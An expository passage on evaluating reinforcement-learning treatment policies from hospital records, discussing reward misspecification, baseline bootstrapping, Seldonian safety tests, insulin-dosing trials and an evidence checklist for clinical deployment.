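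Suppose the ventilator designer was thinking of patients whose risk of reintubation is 2 percent whether they come off the ventilator today or tomorrow. Extubating today is best for them with or without a penalty for reintubation, so we can't tell from the written reward whether the designer wants the penalty. For borderline patients, the penalty changes which decision is best. With a penalty of 10, which gives the worst case for both decisions, extubating today scores −4.2 and waiting scores −2.4, so a cautious policy waits. Waiting scores 0.2 points lower than extubating today if the designer wanted no penalty, and 1.8 points higher if the designer wanted one. Unlike constraint inference, this argument doesn't depend on what the doctors did, so there is no risk of mistaking their habits for rules.

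The result depends on where each reward places its zero. Adding 10 points to every score under the reward with the penalty doesn't change the ranking of the actions under that reward, but it makes the scores without the penalty the worst cases, and those favour extubating today. Measuring each score against past practice avoids this. If doctors had extubated 10 of 100 such patients today, extubating all of them would be at worst 1.62 points below past practice, and waiting would be at worst 0.02 below.

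In batch learning, the designer also has to say which patients they had in mind, because they never tested the reward anywhere. The reward needs a feature for whatever the designer left out, as it does with Huang and colleagues' worst-case policy.

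## Evidence needed before deployment

Past records are not enough to decide whether a policy retrained on the corrected reward should be used on patients, partly because a hospital would rarely let the policy act alone. Zhao points out that doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so a patient's treatment depends on both the doctor and the policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of the policy acting alone.

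In the example of the 100 patients with identical charts, half of whom have a weak cough, a policy that recommends extubating everyone causes 30 failures if doctors always comply. If doctors overrule it for 45 of the 50 patients with weak coughs, they extubate 55 patients, and only seven or eight extubations fail. The records predate the program, so they can't show how often doctors would overrule it, whether its advice would arrive in time, or whether frequent alerts would make staff stop reading them.

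Some methods do give limited guarantees from records alone, and a designer can apply them before exposing any patient to the policy.

### Copying past practice where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simple rule. The designer chooses a minimum count m. If the records contain an action in some state fewer than m times, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the doctors did:

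π(a|s) = b(a|s) whenever N(s, a) < m

N(s, a) is the number of times the action appears in that state. The policy then gives the rest of its probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose that in one state doctors waited 70 percent of the time, extubated by day 29.9 percent of the time and extubated at night 0.1 percent of the time. With 1,000 records and a minimum of m = 20, only night-time extubation falls below the minimum, with 1 record. The policy therefore extubates at night 0.1 percent of the time and spends the other 99.9 percent on either waiting or daytime extubation, whichever scores higher.

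Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true value is no more than ζ below that of past practice, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √((2/m) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − estimated gain

V_max is the largest possible value, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated gain is the policy's advantage over past practice in a model built from the records. A larger m tightens the guarantee but leaves the policy less room to improve.

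The formula is too loose to be useful for a problem as large as a hospital's. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions, values up to 100, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, it would take about 17 billion records of each action in each state to reduce the first term to 10 points. The formula is loose even for the small grid on which Laroche and colleagues tested the method, where the first term is about 128 at m = 20, although the grid has only 25 states and no value above 1.

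The case for the method is therefore mostly experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records for the grid and measured the average performance of the resulting policies and the performance of the worst 1 percent. Ordinary batch learning improved on past practice on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large datasets, because a few actions appeared only once or twice in the data. The new method stayed close to or above past practice in nearly all settings. In a simulated helicopter task, an ordinary deep Q-network did worse than the policy that had produced the data, while the new method improved the average at m = 1 and the worst tenth of runs from m = 8. When past practice was poor, ordinary learning did better on small datasets because the new method copied too much of past practice.

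The method also requires the probability that the doctors chose each action. Simão (2023) proved in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a guarantee is still possible when analysts estimate those probabilities from the records.

The guarantee applies to value under the written reward, so it doesn't correct errors in that reward. As with the pessimistic algorithms, only a shortage of data protects patients from night-time extubation. With more than 20,000 records of a night-time state, extubation reaches the minimum count of 20, and a policy whose reward slightly favours it extubates every patient in that state. The protection also requires the state to include the hour. Otherwise, the program counts night-time and daytime extubations together, and there is no shortage of data.

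### Testing harms that the user names

A different approach lets the user state which outcomes are unacceptable and requires evidence about each one. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For each harm, the user supplies a measure g, which is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and a maximum probability δ. The algorithm a, which turns records D into a policy, must satisfy

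Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A typical version works as follows:

1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy that should earn a high reward and pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate a confidence bound for each harm.
4. Return the candidate if every bound is acceptable. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found" and leave current practice in place.

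The user only needs to know how to recognise the harm in a record, not which policies cause it. For the ventilator, a stay could score −1 if it includes a reintubation and 0 if it doesn't. The requirement could then be that the new policy's average score is no lower than the doctors', which avoids having to decide how many ventilator-days a reintubation is worth.

The probability δ applies to repeated runs of the algorithm on fresh sets of records, and a run that returns no solution counts as safe. If 100 runs returned ten policies and five of those were unsafe, the algorithm would meet a 5 percent limit even though half of the policies it returned were unsafe.

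Reusing the held-out records also weakens the test. A designer whose policy fails may change the reward, retrain and test again. If each of 20 unsafe policies has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The designer can divide δ by the number of planned attempts, or set some records aside for a single final test.

### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Before each meal, a simulated patient injects

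(blood glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrates in the meal/CR

where CF and CR are settings that a doctor has to tune for each person. The experiment started with a doctor's range for each setting, 10 to 15 for CF and 8.5 to 11 for CR, and drew a random pair every day. The algorithm could keep the full range or switch to one of 27 smaller ones.

The reward penalised blood glucose for being above or below the target, with twice the weight on readings that were too low. The safety requirement was that low blood glucose, measured separately, should not become more common, with δ = 0.05. Because there were only 27 candidates, this version tested all of them on the same data instead of holding some data back. To compensate, it used a stricter error rate for each test, 0.05/28, or about 0.18 percent.

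Over 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a range that made low blood glucose more common. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always did with five. A similar algorithm without the safety test often made low blood glucose more common, even though its reward penalised it. One reason is that a bad range can look good by chance in a few weeks of data. Another is that the reward allows a policy to accept more low readings in return for fewer high ones.

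A later tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, used another simulated patient and did hold back half of the data. None of its 100 trials broke the safety requirement. The algorithm returned its first solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to return one every time, so the amount of data required depends on the set-up. In the developers' first attempt, the program could also choose the size of the new range and kept shrinking it until only a few recorded days fell inside, so they had to fix the size at a third of the original area.

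In both experiments, the program drew the settings at random, so the researchers knew the probability of every action and no hidden factor could have influenced it. Hospital records lack this advantage. For the patients with unrecorded coughs, the rate estimated from the records is 14 failed extubations per 100 patients, but the true rate is 30. With enough such records, the policy would pass a test with a limit of 20.

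### Several rewards at once

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) combined the two ideas. Its method maximises a weighted sum of several reward signals, such as one for ventilator time and one for reintubation, with weights λ chosen by the user. The new policy must also, with high probability, do at least as well as past practice on each signal, up to a small margin. To keep the estimates reliable, the method limits how far the policy can move from past practice where data are scarce.

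Limiting how much worse the policy can do than the doctors on each signal protects against a badly chosen weight. If the designer puts zero weight on reintubation, the policy still can't cause many more reintubations than the doctors did. On 100 random grids with pits to avoid, the share of runs that made either signal worse stayed below the chosen limit of 10 percent. Learning from the weighted sum alone often failed, regardless of the amount of data.

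Satija and colleagues then used records of 20,954 sepsis patients. One reward signal gave +100 for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 points whenever the policy chose a treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in that state. The table shows off-policy estimates of both. The second is shown as a penalty, so lower values are better for it.

| Weights (survival, rare treatments) | Method | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
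|---|---|---|---|
| – | Doctors | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| (1, 0) | Weighted sum only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| (1, 0) | With the safety requirement | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| (0, 1) | Weighted sum only | 58.27 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | With the safety requirement | 76.07 | 0.07 |
| (1, 1) | Weighted sum only | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| (1, 1) | With the safety requirement | 86.77 | 2.53 |

With all the weight on survival, the safety requirement kept the policy close to what doctors already did. This meant giving up a score of 97.68, but that score was probably unrealistic. Ignoring discounting, it would mean about one death in 86 patients, compared with about one in six under the doctors.

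With equal weights, the safety requirement made almost no difference, because including the second signal had already solved the problem. This probably also explains much of the improvement in another of the paper's results. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors usually gave no vasopressor. A policy trained only on survival recommended one in 562 of those states, while the safe policy with equal weights did so in 93. A designer could have gotten the part of that improvement that came from the second signal without the safety requirement.

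Requiring improvement on every signal can also block a change that the designer wants. Suppose doctors extubate 10 of 100 identical borderline ventilator patients today and make the rest wait, which leads to 138 ventilator-days and 12 reintubations. Extubating one more patient today saves 0.2 ventilator-days but adds 0.2 reintubations, and extubating one fewer does the reverse. Both changes worsen one signal, so the method can't make either one beyond the small margin. It therefore keeps the doctors' trade-off even if they are too cautious, and can improve on their practice only by finding differences between patients.

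### Harms that nobody listed

Baseline bootstrapping limits losses on the written reward, and Seldonian methods limit the harms that users define. If neither the reward nor those definitions include a unit's rule against night-time extubation, a policy can pass every test while breaking the rule every night. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address "the problem of avoiding undesirable behavior that the user never considered". The rare-treatment signal can partly substitute for a complete list of constraints, but like any count, it can't detect that a treatment is unusual for the hour if the state leaves out the time.

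Defining a harm also requires choosing a threshold for it. In their audit of the AI Clinician, Festor and colleagues repeated the counts of hazardous decisions over a range of blood pressure thresholds, because doctors have no agreed definition of low or high blood pressure. The conclusion of the comparison with doctors held across the range for three of the four hazards. With a single threshold, readers could not have ruled out that it was chosen to suit the result. Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

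### Zhao's evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical policy in six stages. Later stages depend on the earlier ones and don't replace them. The last column gives invented examples for the ventilator.

| Stage | Typical evidence | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Clinicians review the states, actions and reward | A nurse notices that nothing discourages extubation at night |
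| Identification | Audits of coverage, missing data and hidden influences on treatment | Doctors relied on cough strength, which the charts omit |
| Estimation | Several off-policy estimates, with uncertainty and simple baselines | Two estimators disagree about whether the policy helps |
| Stress testing | Changes to the reward, patient groups and hospital conditions | The policy fails when fewer staff are on duty |
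| Prospective study | Silent trials, randomised trials or a controlled rollout | Advice arrives after the morning round |
| Lifecycle | Monitoring, re-evaluation and a plan for withdrawal | A new breathing mask changes the risk of reintubation |

Zhao's ladder comes from a narrative review, and nobody has yet shown that policies that reach its higher rungs perform better. It mainly helps people avoid mistaking one kind of evidence for another. Most of the studies Zhao surveyed are retrospective, and a high estimated value in such a study is an early result that provides little evidence about whether care would improve.

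Zhao also argues that sensitivity to the reward should be "a primary analysis rather than a minor ablation" (an ablation is a side experiment that removes or changes one component). If a small change in the reward leads to a very different policy, the study has found a problem with the specification and has not identified a best policy.

The borderline ventilator patients are an example of what such an analysis could show. For them, waiting a day is better when it lowers the risk of reintubation by more than 1/(4 + p), where p is the penalty per reintubation. If clinicians agree only that p is between 5 and 20, waiting is right for any patient whose risk would fall by more than about 11 percentage points, and extubating is right for any patient whose risk would fall by less than about 4. Between those figures, the right choice depends on the exact value of p, which the clinicians haven't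 agreed on. The policy could withhold a recommendation for these patients, which fits Zhao's view that uncertainty should change what a system does.

Reward sensitivity is tested in the fourth stage of the ladder, stress testing. That seems late, because the test requires only retraining and could save the effort of estimating the value of a policy that depends on an arbitrary reward weight.

### Silent runs and trials

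In a silent run, the program receives live data and records its recommendations, but the staff don't see them. This is the easiest way to find some faults that don't show up in old records. For example, laboratory results may arrive hours after the time on the chart, or the policy may recommend extubation at 2 a.m. in a unit that never extubates patients at that hour. A silent run doesn't show how the recommendations would affect patients, because doctors still make the treatment decisions without them.

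Some recent studies are still at the retrospective stage. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, from October 2025, is a retrospective single-centre simulation study. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* describes its policy for prescribing herbal medicine as "hypothesis-generating" and recommends prospective trials before routine use. Patients whose treatment matched that policy were more often in remission, but the paper acknowledges that they may simply have received better care in general.

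Research on insulin dosing has gone further, to testing on patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that learned to adjust insulin by interacting with a model of patients. After simulations and a blinded comparison with doctors, the researchers used it to treat 16 patients. Their mean daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had severe hypoglycaemia.

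The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much glucose would have fallen under ordinary hospital care. The absence of severe events is also weak evidence of safety. If 17 percent of patients were prone to one, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none occurred in a group of 16. The reward and the trial's main outcome both measured glucose, so a goal missing from the reward, such as sparing patients extra injections, would be missing from that outcome too.

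*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, the multicentre trial compared the system's doses with those of senior endocrinologists over five days. Patients spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6 percent with the doctors. The confidence interval for the difference was −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, which met the trial's standard for being no worse than the doctors. The review describes the system as machine learning, a broader category than reinforcement learning, so the trial is more useful as an example of how to test a dosing policy than as evidence on whether learned policies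 work.

Glucose responds within hours, so five days is long enough to be informative. Rarer outcomes require far more patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in reintubation from 10 to 12 percent, a trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group, more in total than the 6,883 admissions in the 2020 ventilator study. Zhao recommends micro-randomised trials for phone messages and other low-risk actions. These trials collect evidence faster because they randomise each decision instead of each patient, but they would be hard to justify for decisions about removing a breathing tube.

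A trial can succeed despite a fault in the reward if doctors keep overriding the system's bad recommendations. For example, if staff ignore every 2 a.m. recommendation, those recommendations do no harm and the outcomes look good. The fault starts to affect care if staff come to trust the system or the hospital automates the decision. The trial should therefore record every override and the reason for it.

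### What a reviewer should ask to see

Zhao proposes that each study publish an "evidence card" listing its assumptions, the policies it rejected and the highest stage it reached. The narrower list below focuses on faults in the reward.

| Ask to see | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Every reward term, its weight, the discount factor and who chose them | A forgotten goal, or a weight that nobody chose deliberately |
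| Total rewards for real stays edited to break known rules | An omitted rule that no doctor ever broke |
| Policies trained across the range of weights that clinicians accept | Advice that depends on an arbitrary number |
| Departures from practice by patient group and hour, across several random seeds | A rule broken in only one group, or unstable training |
| The number of patients behind each major departure | A recommendation based on a handful of lucky outcomes |
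| The hidden influence needed to cancel the estimated benefit | Doctors acting on something the charts omit |
| Tests of each named harm on unused records, with the number of attempts | A policy that passed by chance |
| A log of recommendations from a silent run | Late data, or advice at times when the unit can't act safely |
| Trial outcomes that the reward leaves out, and all overrides | A missing goal, or a fault that doctors keep correcting |
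| A monitoring plan and the name of the person who can switch the system off | Harm that begins after patients, staff or treatments change |
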